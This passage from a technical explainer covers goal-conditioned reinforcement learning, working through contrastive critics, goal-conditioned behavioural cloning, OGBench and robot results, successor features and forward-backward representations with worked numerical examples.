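In a random environment, one can't calculate the residual from a single next state, because the squared difference includes the randomness of that state and is positive even for a perfect estimate. In a continuous space, one also has to choose a region and compare total visits to it, since the spike at the current state has no density. The residual covers only the transitions in the data, so it can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong for unrecorded actions.

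Comparing the estimate with held-out future states avoids these problems, but it requires running the policy or having fresh recordings of it. Farebrother and colleagues ran each policy for 1,000 steps from 64 starting states and drew 2,048 states from each run at geometrically distributed times. At $\gamma=0.99$, only about 0.004% of the discounted future lies beyond 1,000 steps. They compared these states with generated ones, using the two errors in the table and the likelihood of the true states. Value error alone can miss mistakes about states that give little reward, and a new goal may be one of those states.

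One can check a critic's calibration in the same way. In a held-out set where half the examples are positive, about two thirds of the examples with an output near 0.69 should be positive.

The number of separate runs matters more than the number of states drawn from each. One run per starting state was enough for Farebrother and colleagues because their policies and simulated physics were deterministic. In the fork with a coin-tossing policy, the true occupancy of $g_1$ is 0.2025, but an estimate from 2,048 draws from one run would be either near 0.81 or exactly 0. With one draw from each of 100 runs, the standard error would be about 0.04.

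## Turning occupancy estimates into a goal-reaching policy

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions on the way to a goal $g$. The safe action reaches $g$ with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.3. Both take equally long when they work, and the agent stays at $g$ once it arrives, so the occupancy of $g$ is three times as high after the safe action. A policy for reaching $g$ should therefore take the safe action, even if the agents that gathered the data rarely did.

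### Choosing actions with the critic

The contrastive critic estimates the log of the ratio between $p(g\mid s,a)$ and $p(g)$. Eysenbach and colleagues draw states and goals from the recorded experience and train a goal-conditioned policy to make the critic's output large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\big[f(s,a,g)\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\big[\log p(g\mid s,a)\big]-\log p(g).$$

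The last term does not contain the action, so it does not affect which action is best. For example, suppose all recordings start from the state in question, and past agents chose the safe action 10% of the time. The ratios are then 2.5 and 0.83, and the critic outputs 0.92 for the safe action and −0.18 for the risky one. If we add recordings from elsewhere that make $g$ ten times rarer, the outputs rise to 3.22 and 2.12. The difference between the two actions' outputs is $\log 3=1.10$ in both cases.

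With a short list of actions, the agent can take the action with the highest $f$. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, a policy network proposes an action, and training shifts the proposal in the direction that increases $f$. Either way, the policy ends up putting all its probability on the best action. On tasks with camera images, Eysenbach and colleagues also reward the policy for randomness. If this entropy bonus has weight $\alpha$, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{f/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, it would choose the safe action 75% of the time.

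This depends on the critic having no error that varies with the action. An InfoNCE critic can have such an error because its objective leaves room for an arbitrary offset that can differ between actions. Adding 1.2 to the output for the risky action would be enough to rank it first. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the offset towards the same value for every action.

### Imitating trajectories that reached the goal

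Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) is a simpler way to use the same recordings. It relabels goals in hindsight and trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. No critic is necessary. By Bayes' rule, if past agents chose action $a$ with probability $\beta(a\mid s)$, the policy learns

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\beta(a\mid s)\,p(g\mid s,a)}{\sum_{b}\beta(b\mid s)\,p(g\mid s,b)}.$$

In the example, the safe action gets $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ and the risky one $0.9\times0.3=0.27$, so the policy takes the safe action only 25% of the time. Most trajectories that reached $g$ began with the risky action because agents tried it so often. The critic divides out how often each action was tried, so its ratio for the safe action is three times its ratio for the risky one.

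| Policy | Share of safe actions | Chance of reaching $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 10% | 36% |
| Imitation of relabelled trajectories | 25% | 45% |
| Highest critic output | 100% | 90% |

Imitation still improves on past behaviour. If the agent can gather new data while pursuing $g$ and imitate again, the odds of the safe action triple each time, so its share rises to 50%, 75% and then 90%. A fixed dataset allows only one round. The bias arises because an action's outcome depends on chance. If each action either always or never led to $g$, imitation would give no weight to actions that fail. Imitation also has an advantage over the critic, since it gives the agent no reason to try actions absent from the data.

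### Learning from an average policy

In the example, the chance of success depends only on the first action. Usually it also depends on the agent's later actions, and a critic trained on pooled recordings estimates that chance under the average past policy.

Suppose action A leads to a junction with an exit to $g$, and past agents took that exit 10% of the time because most of them were going elsewhere. Action B reaches $g$ with probability 0.3 whatever the agent does next, so the critic ranks B above A. But an agent pursuing $g$ could reach it every time by choosing A and then taking that exit. Training with the critic does lead the policy to take that exit, and new data from the improved policy would then raise the estimate for A, but only if the agent still chooses A sometimes.

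*C-Learning* avoids the problem in principle, because its TD targets use the next action of the policy that is pursuing $g$. The Monte Carlo critic needs an argument for why acting on the average policy's values should help at all. Eysenbach and colleagues give one in their Lemma 4.2, for a modified version of their method. The modification is a filter on the training examples. Consider a stretch of trajectory $\tau$ that the agent recorded while pursuing $g$ and that ended in $s_j$. The filter discards it if

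$$\left|\frac{\pi(\tau\mid g)}{\pi(\tau\mid s_j)}-1\right|>\epsilon,$$

that is, if the agent would have been noticeably more or less likely to act this way when pursuing $s_j$. Suppose a half-trained agent in the fork was heading for $g_1$ and turned towards $g_2$ at the junction, which it does 20% of the time for $g_1$ and 80% of the time for $g_2$. The ratio is 0.25, so the filter discards the example at any small $\epsilon$. What remains is data on which the average policy and the policy for the goal nearly agree.

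The lemma assumes a finite table of states and actions and a critic that has reached the optimum of its objective. One round of training then gives a policy whose return, for every goal in use, is at least the old policy's return minus

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This limits the possible loss but does not guarantee a gain. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the possible loss is 0.18. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value in the paper's experiments, it is 1.98, which guarantees nothing because a goal's normalised return is at most about 1. Keeping the possible loss below 0.01 would then require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00005, and a filter that strict would discard most of the data from any agent that behaves differently for different goals.

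The filter sometimes hurt performance in the paper's tests, and Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. The algorithm in those experiments also used neural networks and reused old data many times. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover it, and the case for using it is empirical.

### The 2022 experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with three others: Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, GCBC, and a model that estimates the density of future states directly. They ran each method five times. The tasks, all simulated, included reaching with a robot arm, pushing an object, moving an object from one bin to another, and steering a four-legged "ant" through a U-shaped maze. For the arm, success meant getting within five centimetres of the goal.

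With the positions of joints and objects as input, most methods solved the reaching task, but only the contrastive method solved the bin task, and it also did best on both pushing tasks. The density model did best in the ant maze, where the goal was a pair of coordinates. In a separate test on a pushing task, the contrastive method outperformed the density model once the goal had four or more dimensions. With images as input, the contrastive method stayed below 50% success on the harder pushing task and the bin task, where the three other methods made no progress.

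For learning from a fixed dataset, they added an imitation term to the policy's objective:

$$(1-\lambda)\,f(s,a,g)+\lambda\log\pi(a_{\text{data}}\mid s,g),$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $a_{\text{data}}$ the recorded one. At $\lambda=1$ this is GCBC. They also trained several critics and used the lowest output, which makes the policy less likely to exploit one critic's mistake. The table shows success rates in percent on the AntMaze datasets, with five critics. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a TD method for fixed datasets, and its scores come from earlier work.

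| Dataset | GCBC | Contrastive with imitation | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 65.4 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 60.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| medium-diverse | 67.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| large-play | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

The comparison with GCBC is more informative because both methods learn from relabelled goals and the contrastive method scores higher on every dataset. IQL did not relabel goals, so its lower scores may be weak evidence about TD learning itself.

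### Larger benchmarks

Later results suggest that implementation matters at least as much as these differences between methods. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tuned six methods with similar effort and reran them on two of the AntMaze datasets. On large-diverse, contrastive RL reached 79%, up from 54% in the original paper, and a goal-conditioned version of IQL (GCIQL) reached 64%, up from 30% in earlier work. Both gains are several times larger than the gap between the contrastive method and IQL in 2022.

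AntMaze also tests only one start-goal pair. OGBench has 85 datasets and tests each task on five pairs, with a complete state as the goal. In the single-pair test on large-diverse, GCIQL scored 64% and a method that learns distances between states scored 37%. In the same maze with OGBench's data and five goals, GCIQL scored 34% and the distance-learning method scored 75%.

The table gives selected OGBench success rates in percent, averaged over eight training runs (four for image-based tasks). HIQL uses one policy to choose a nearby subgoal and another to reach it.

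| Task | GCBC | GCIQL | Contrastive | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 34 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, camera images | 4 | 4 | 84 | 53 |
| Ant, maze with random teleporters | 26 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Ant, large maze, short recordings | 3 | 7 | 11 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8 | 27 | 60 | 89 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 6 | 68 | 19 | 15 |
| Robot arm, puzzle with nine buttons | 2 | 95 | 3 | 12 |

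The teleporters send the agent to a random exit, and one of the exits is a dead end. HIQL tends to overestimate the value of entering a teleporter because it learns only state values and treats a lucky transition as something the agent could choose. It drops from first place to second here, while the performance of the contrastive critic, which learns from what actually followed each action, drops less.

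Each short recording covers only part of the way, so the agent has to join several of them. Contrastive RL falls from 83% to 11%, as expected if it improves only one step on the average past policy. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that learn optimal values are better at joining recordings. HIQL's result fits that conclusion, but GCIQL also learns optimal values and falls from 34% to 7%, so learning optimal values is evidently not enough on its own.

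On the robot arm, the order is reversed and GCIQL is far ahead. Park and colleagues leave open whether these tasks need optimal values or just a better estimate of the past policy's values.

These scores date from the first versions of the benchmark, and researchers still use the benchmark today. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a variant that fixes one goal at a time and trains on the reward for that goal. Scores on that variant can't be compared with those in the table, where one policy has to handle every goal.

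### Very deep networks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) trained contrastive RL networks with up to 1,024. The agents gathered their own data in simulation, without demonstrations. To keep training stable, the networks used shortcut connections between blocks of layers, normalisation of each layer's output, and a smooth activation function. Removing the normalisation or the smooth activation made results much worse.

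"1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL" measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near the goal, which resembles occupancy more than a success rate. Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 raised this number two- to fivefold on robot-arm tasks, more than 20-fold in long ant mazes and more than 50-fold on some humanoid tasks. The largest gains partly reflect very low starting points, since a 50-fold gain within 1,000 steps is only possible if the shallow network spent at most 20 steps near the goal.

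Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. In one ant maze, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor.

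Adding layers helped more than widening them. On all three tasks in the comparison, doubling the depth to 8 layers beat the widest 4-layer network. The TD methods in the study gained nothing from depth beyond 4 layers. The contrastive method with deep networks beat all the other methods on eight of ten tasks. The other two were humanoid mazes, where an ordinary TD method did well. Deeper networks also take much longer to train. In one of these mazes, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

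The gains did not carry over to fixed datasets. When Wang and colleagues increased the depth from 4 to 64 layers on three OGBench datasets, performance dropped sharply on two and rose slightly on one. A larger network can fit more detail, but with a fixed dataset the agent cannot test what the network has inferred.

### Real robots

*Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) also found that a larger network can hurt performance when the data is fixed. The policies were trained on camera images, using the TD form of the contrastive objective and an imitation term. On a simulated drawer task, a policy with a three-layer image encoder succeeded 81% of the time, and one with a standard 18-layer encoder succeeded 28% of the time, probably because it overfitted. Starting the last layer's weights extremely close to zero raised success from 33% to 82%. Layer normalisation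 and random cropping of the images were also important. Each figure comes from three training runs.

With all these choices, the method beat the alternatives on four of five simulated manipulation tasks. Zheng and colleagues then trained it on recordings of a real robot arm doing household tasks. After this training, the arm could carry out manipulation tasks when a user gave it a single image of the desired result.

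*PRTS* applies the contrastive objective on a much larger scale, to a model with about four billion parameters that controls a robot from images and a written instruction. The instruction serves as the goal. Since an instruction is not a state that appears later in a trajectory, training weights each recorded state and action by $\gamma^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left until the task is complete. The critic's output then rises as the robot approaches completion. Pretraining combined this objective with imitation and general visual reasoning on 167 billion tokens, and took about a week on 64 processors.

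After pretraining, the team attached a new action module and trained it purely to imitate demonstrations, so the robot does not choose actions by maximising the critic. The contrastive objective affects behaviour only through the internal representations learned in pretraining. As the earlier example shows, if the demonstrations include only successes, the objective gives a risky action that worked the same weight as a safe one that took equally long, so the critic cannot learn that the risky one fails more often.

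The team tested the model against two leading robot models, π0 and π0.5, on 14 real tasks with 20 trials each. On 11 tasks with a two-armed robot, one trained model succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% for π0.5 and 67.3% for π0. The gap was widest on a two-minute office task, at 95% against 40% for π0.5. On three precise assembly and arrangement tasks with another robot, the averages were 90% and 75%. With so few trials, each task's rate is uncertain by roughly ten points, but the office task's gap of 19 successes to 8 is hard to attribute to luck.

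These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the contrastive objective, because the models also differ in their pretraining data and architecture. To isolate it, the team trained a second version without the objective and compared the two in simulation. On the standard LIBERO tasks, where there was little room for improvement, the objective raised average success only from 97.8% to 98.4%. When conditions such as the camera, the lighting and the robot's starting position were varied, it raised success from 76.5% to 81.4%. Most of that gain came from tests that changed the robot's starting position (16.3 points) or added sensor noise (9 points). This is good evidence that learning to predict goals improves a robot's representations, but it does not test whether a critic at this scale can choose actions.

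### Recognising common failures

If an agent explores too little, its success rate stays near zero and a map of the states it has visited is empty around the goal. A better learner does not fix this. Wang and colleagues had one network gather data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network gathered the data, but both did badly when a shallow network gathered it. Training a larger network on the same data is therefore a useful test, because if it does no better, the data are probably the problem.

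When a failure comes from actions outside the data, the critic's output for the policy's chosen actions is high, often higher than for any recorded action in similar states, but the agent performs badly when it runs. Maximising the critic leads the policy to whatever actions the critic overestimates, and nothing in a fixed dataset corrects the error. Increasing the weight of the imitation term helps, as does recording more varied actions. In OGBench's simplest cube task, success fell from 99% to 6% when the demonstrator's actions had no random noise. Data from a flawless expert can be worse than noisier data because they don't show what happens after a slightly different action.

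A critic can also be accurate on average but give nearly the same output for every action. At $\gamma=0.99$, an action that delays arrival by one step lowers the correct output by only 0.01, while starting 100 steps further away lowers it by 1. Errors of 0.02 can therefore put the wrong action first, even if the critic predicts future states well and passes the calibration and total-mass tests. The agent then dithers, or behaves as it would under the imitation term alone. To check for this, one can hold the state and goal fixed, vary the action, and compare the spread of outputs with the disagreement between critics from separate training runs. If the disagreement is as large as the spread, the ranking of actions is mostly noise. Scoring a sequence of actions together, as *PRTS* does, makes the differences larger and easier to learn.

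## From single goals to arbitrary rewards

A robot may have to wait at either of two charging points, or cross a room without entering a forbidden area. Neither task is a single goal, but like any reward on states, both are weighted sums of goals, with negative weights for places to avoid. With a weight $w(g)$ for each state,

$$r(x)=\sum_g w(g)\,r_g(x)=(1-\gamma)\,w(x).$$

An agent that has learned to reach every goal has also learned the optimal value of each one. Adding up these values with the right weights gives wrong answers for a new reward, even in the fork.

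### When values add up

For a fixed policy, addition is correct, because $V=MR$ is linear in the reward:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\sum_g w(g)\,p^\pi(g\mid s,a).$$

Optimal values do not add up in this way, because each comes from a different policy. If no weight is negative, their sum is at least as high as what the agent can earn:

$$\max_\pi\sum_g w(g)\,p^\pi(g\mid s,a)\ \le\ \sum_g w(g)\,\max_\pi p^\pi(g\mid s,a).$$

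In the fork with the earlier weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 on $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, the two sides are:

| First action | Sum of optimal goal values | Most the agent can earn |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.81 |
| R | 1.5 × 0.81 = 1.215 | 1.215 |

The agent cannot end in both $g_1$ and $g_2$, so R is best. An agent that adds optimal goal values goes left and earns two thirds of what it could have.

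With negative weights, the sum can also be too low. Suppose $g_1$ has weight 1 and $g_2$ has weight −1. The sum for L is then $0.81-0.81=0$, the same as for R, although an agent that goes left can earn 0.81 by turning towards $g_1$. This happens because the optimal value of $g_2$ measures how well the agent can reach $g_2$, not how well it can avoid $g_2$.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that learning to reach every target does not teach an agent to go to the nearest of several targets, or to reach one while avoiding others.

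### One step of improvement

One alternative is to compute values under a fixed policy, where addition is correct, and choose the action with the highest value. This is one step of policy improvement. The table shows the result for the coin-tossing policy.

| Weights | L, then coin toss | R | L, then best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1.5 on $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ | 0.81 | 1.215 | 0.81 |
| 1 on $g_1$, 0.6 on $g_3$ | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.81 |

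With the first set of weights, the agent correctly picks R. With the second set, it picks R again and earns 0.486, although it could earn 0.81 by going left and then to $g_1$. The value of L is too low because it is computed for an agent that tosses a coin at $J$.

An improvement step never makes a policy worse. Here it raises the value at $s_0$ from 0.446 to 0.486, and the improved policy now turns towards $g_1$ at $J$. If the agent computes the successor measure of the improved policy and repeats the step, it picks L, which then has a value of 0.81. But each repetition requires a new successor measure, which takes a lot of training to learn, and the agent would have to start again for every new reward.

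### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Another option is to learn the futures of several policies in advance and choose among them when the reward arrives. Barreto and colleagues proposed this in 2017, using successor features. They describe each state by a short list of numbers $\varphi(s)$, such as a robot's speed and height, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, $r(s)=\varphi(s)^\top w$. For each policy, the agent learns the discounted sum of future features:

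$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\varphi(S_t)\ \Big|\ S_0=s,\ A_0=a\Big],\qquad Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

With one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is a row of the successor measure.

Given policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and a new $w$, the agent acts by generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

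In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its policies. Suppose the agent at the fork has one policy for each of the three goals. With weights of 1 on $g_1$ and 0.6 on $g_3$, the best value for L is 0.81, from the policy for $g_1$, and the best value for R is 0.486, so the agent correctly goes left. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 on the three goals, the policies for $g_1$ and $g_2$ each give L a value of 0.81. The agent uses the maximum of these values instead of their sum, so it correctly goes right.

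The new policy is at least as good as every policy in the set. Let $Q_{\max}$ be the highest of the $n$ Q-functions at each state and action. The new policy acts greedily on $Q_{\max}$, so in every state its action has at least as high a value under $Q_{\max}$ as $\pi_i$'s action has under $Q^{\pi_i}$, for any $i$. Applying the new policy's Bellman equation to $Q_{\max}$ therefore never lowers it. Repeating this converges to the new policy's true Q-function, which must then be at least $Q_{\max}$.

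The result may still be far from optimal. If the set contains only the coin-tossing policy and one that always goes right, the agent repeats the earlier mistake of choosing R for 0.486. The features can also be inadequate, as Touati and Ollivier point out, because arbitrary goals require one feature per goal state and a continuous space has infinitely many states.

In 2018, Borsa and colleagues used universal successor features to remove the need for a fixed list of policies. They index the policies by a vector $z$ and define $\pi_z$ as the policy that maximises $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$, where $\psi(\cdot,\cdot,z)$ are the successor features of $\pi_z$ itself. The method still needs to be given the features $\varphi$, but if the reward is exactly $\varphi(s)^\top w$, then $\pi_w$ is optimal.

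### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward (FB) representation uses the same way of indexing policies, but learns the features from the successor measure. It consists of two functions whose values are vectors of length $d$. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes the future after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi_z$. The backward function $B(x)$ describes how the agent can come to be in $x$. With $\rho$ for the distribution of recorded states, the functions have to satisfy two conditions for every $z$:

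$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,dx)=F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)\,\rho(dx),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

In the first condition, the inner product of the two vectors equals the density of the successor measure. The second defines the policies. (Touati and Ollivier use pairs of a state and an action as destinations, which also covers rewards for actions. For rewards on states, states are enough.)

When a reward arrives, the agent averages $B$ over recorded states, weighted by the reward, to get a task vector:

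$$z_R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x)B(x)\big].$$

It then follows $\pi_{z_R}$. If the factorisation is exact, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward, and the proof takes only three steps.

1. For any $z$, the Q-function of $\pi_z$ under the reward is the integral of $r(x)$ against $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,dx)$. By the first condition, this equals $F(s,a,z)^\top z_R$.
2. Setting $z=z_R$, the Q-function of $\pi_{z_R}$ is $F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R$.
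3. By the second condition, $\pi_{z_R}$ always takes the action that maximises this expression. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own Q-function satisfies the optimality equation, so it is optimal.

The fork has an exact representation with $d=6$, one entry per state. Let $B(x)$ be $1/\rho(x)$ in the entry for $x$ and 0 elsewhere. The task vector is then the list of rewards, and $F(s,a,z)$ is the row of the successor measure for the policy that is optimal for those rewards. With rewards of 1, 1 and 1.5 on the three goals, $F(s_0,L,z)^\top z=8.1$ and $F(s_0,R,z)^\top z=12.15$, so the agent goes right.

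FB can combine goals by adding their task vectors, even though the goals' optimal values cannot be added in this way. The vector for "the nearer of $g_1$ and $g_2$" is the sum of the vectors for $g_1$ and $g_2$. The agent evaluates $F$ at this sum, so $F$ describes the future under a policy chosen for the combined task. Similarly, to reach $g$ while avoiding $h$, one can use $z=B(g)-\lambda B(h)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

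A single goal $g$ is the special case $z=B(g)$. The exact task vector for a reward at $g$ is a positive multiple of $B(g)$, but scaling a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. The product $F(s,a,B(g))^\top B(g)$ is then the density of visits to $g$ by an agent pursuing $g$, which is the optimal goal value from earlier. Replacing only the last vector with $B(x)$ gives the density of that agent's visits to another state $x$.

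### Training without rewards

The two conditions depend on each other. $F$ has to describe the futures of the policies $\pi_z$, and these policies depend on $F$. Training therefore adjusts them together. It draws a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$, an independent recorded state $x$ and a random task vector $z$, and takes $a'=\pi_z(s')$ as the next action. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^\top\bar B(x)\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s)\big],$$

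where the bars mark slowly updated copies that stay fixed during each step. This is the earlier update for the successor measure, with $F^\top B$ as the model of the density.

Doubling $F$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged, so a second loss keeps the components of $B$ uncorrelated and at a fixed scale. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) adds a third loss that focuses training on $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, the only product the policy uses.

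In practice the factorisation is never exact, so Touati and Ollivier also bound the cost of errors. Suppose that, for the task vector in use, $F^\top B$ differs from the true density by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over recorded states, whatever the starting state and action. The policy's value is then within

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

of the optimum. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 1% of the total number of discounted visits. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the possible loss is 3, out of a maximum value of 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is 300, three times the maximum value, so it guarantees nothing.

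The task vector can also be wrong if the agent has to estimate it from a few observed rewards. With a perfect factorisation and $N$ samples, the agent would follow the optimal policy for a reward that is nonzero only at those $N$ states. A smaller $d$ reduces this overfitting by smoothing the reward, but also loses detail. The samples must also come from the distribution used in training, or the agent has to correct for the difference.

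Touati and Ollivier tested FB on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman, with three training runs each. On single goals, FB with a large enough $d$ matched a goal-conditioned Q-learning agent. With $d=25$ in the discrete maze, the agent often stopped next to its goal because the representation blurred the reward over neighbouring squares. They also showed successful runs in which the agent avoided forbidden positions or went to the nearer of two targets, but gave no success rates for these tasks.

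### Two numbers on a clock

The choice of $d$ matters more for arbitrary rewards than for single goals. Touati and Ollivier give an example on a ring, which we can take to be the twelve hours on a clock face. The agent can move one hour either way or stay. Let $B(h)$ be the position of hour $h$ on the clock face, a vector of two numbers, and let $F$ be the position of the hour that the agent's action leads to. For a goal at hour $g$,

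$$F(h,a,z)^\top B(g)=\cos\big(30^\circ\,(h+a-g)\big).$$

This product is largest for the action that brings the agent closest to $g$. The products give the optimal policy for each individual goal, although they are not visit counts, since some are negative. An $n$-dimensional grid that wraps around needs only $2n$ numbers. Touati and Ollivier could not show that training would find such a solution.

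If there are rewards at both 2 and 4 o'clock, their vectors add up to a multiple of $B(3)$, so the agent goes to 3 and stays there, where it gets no reward. It does this even if it starts at 2. With rewards at 12 and 6, the vectors cancel, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Penalties at 12 and 6 also give the zero vector, so the agent would have to behave the same way for both tasks.

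The failure at 3 o'clock follows a general pattern. If $B$ is fixed and training finds the best $F$ for it, the agent behaves optimally for the closest reward that is a weighted sum of the components of $B$. On the clock, these rewards are smooth waves with one peak. Touati and Ollivier expect training to favour smooth rewards in general, since a limited $d$ captures long-range movement first.

### The 2026 critique

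Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Touati and Ollivier had already proved that this many are enough. The successor measure over these pairs is an invertible matrix, so it has full rank, and the rank of a product of two matrices cannot exceed their shared dimension. For rewards on states alone, the same reasoning gives one dimension per state, which is six for the fork, twelve for the clock, and infinitely many for a continuous space.

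Below this number, some non-zero reward always has a task vector of zero, so the agent's estimate of the optimal Q-function is zero everywhere. If the reward's true optimal values aren't all zero, scaling up the reward makes the error arbitrarily large. This is less serious than it sounds, because the optimal values grow by the same factor and the relative error stays at 100%. The more serious problem is the one in the clock example, where the reward has no effect on the agent's behavior. Whether this matters depends on which rewards users will want. Touati and Ollivier acknowledged in 2021 that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

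For a fixed policy, each round of the Bellman equation brings any two estimates closer together by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated rounds converge to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues' third result is that the corresponding operation in FB is not a contraction of this kind. Rotating all the vectors in $F$ and $B$ by the same angle leaves every product $F^\top B$ unchanged, so the estimate of the successor measure is the same before and after the rotation. But the task vectors $z$ do not rotate, so the policies that maximise $F^\top z$ can change, and the next round can then produce two different estimates. The standard proof that training converges therefore does not apply, although, as Zheng and colleagues say, this does not prove that training fails to converge.

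They therefore ran FB in an environment with three states, where they could compute everything exactly. From the first state, the agent's three actions let it stay or move to either of the other two states, which it can never leave. They used nine dimensions, enough for an exact representation, and trained for 100,000 steps, but the squared error in the successor measure levelled off at about 0.04. Predictions also failed to scale correctly when they rescaled and shifted the reward. The errors persisted with other learning rates, network designs and training objectives, and in a second environment with five states.

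This is good evidence that FB does not reach its exact solution in practice, but the learned policies were nearly optimal. Their average divergence from the optimal policy was about 0.01, the same as that of an agent that takes the best action 99% of the time.

### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues propose removing the circular dependence by learning the successor measure of the policy that generated the data. $F$ no longer takes $z$ as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the dataset instead of $\pi_z$. The task vector $z_R$ is still the average of $r(x)B(x)$, and the agent chooses the action that maximises $F(s,a)^\top z_R$. They call this one-step FB because it improves on the past behaviour by a single step.

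In the three-state environment, all of one-step FB's errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. The comparison favours one-step FB because it had to fit only one fixed matrix and could adjust each entry of its representations directly, while FB had to fit a different matrix for every task vector using a small neural network.

One-step FB is not optimal, even though it fits its target so closely. If the data in the fork come from agents that choose by tossing a coin, even a perfect one-step FB goes right when $g_1$ has weight 1 and $g_3$ has weight 0.6. It earns 0.486, whereas an exact FB representation would go left and earn 0.81. Which method does better in practice depends on whether FB's errors lose more reward than one-step FB's missing steps of improvement.

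Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten simulated domains with four or five tasks each. The agents trained on recordings without rewards, then inferred the task vector from 100,000 transitions labelled with rewards. The comparison included five other methods, three of which appear in the table. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. ICVF learns how likely an agent trying to reach one state is to visit another, and TD-JEPA learns to predict representations of later states.

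| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Robot arm, one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Robot arm, drawer, window and cube | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
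| One cube, camera images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Drawer, window and cube, camera images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

The first four rows show total rewards, with a maximum of 1,000 (250 for the Jaco arm), and the others show success rates in percent. State-based results are averages over eight training runs, and image-based results are averages over four.

One-step FB scores higher than FB in eight domains, but only the cheetah, the quadruped and the Jaco arm show a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs. The paper gives the average gain as 24% in one place and 1.4 times in another. Neither figure is very informative, because one domain improves by 399 points and others by one or two.

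Both versions do badly on goals when they receive positions rather than images. In the one-cube task, FB succeeds 2% of the time, one-step FB 3% and HILP 30%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this is because a reward at a single goal makes the task vector depend on the value of $B$ at one point, while HILP and ICVF learn about distances to goals directly. In the OGBench results above, the best methods trained only to reach goals did better on one cube and in the large ant maze. The comparison is rough because those agents received the goal and did not have to infer it from rewards, but the gap is very large. On this evidence, a user who only needs single goals has little reason to choose FB.

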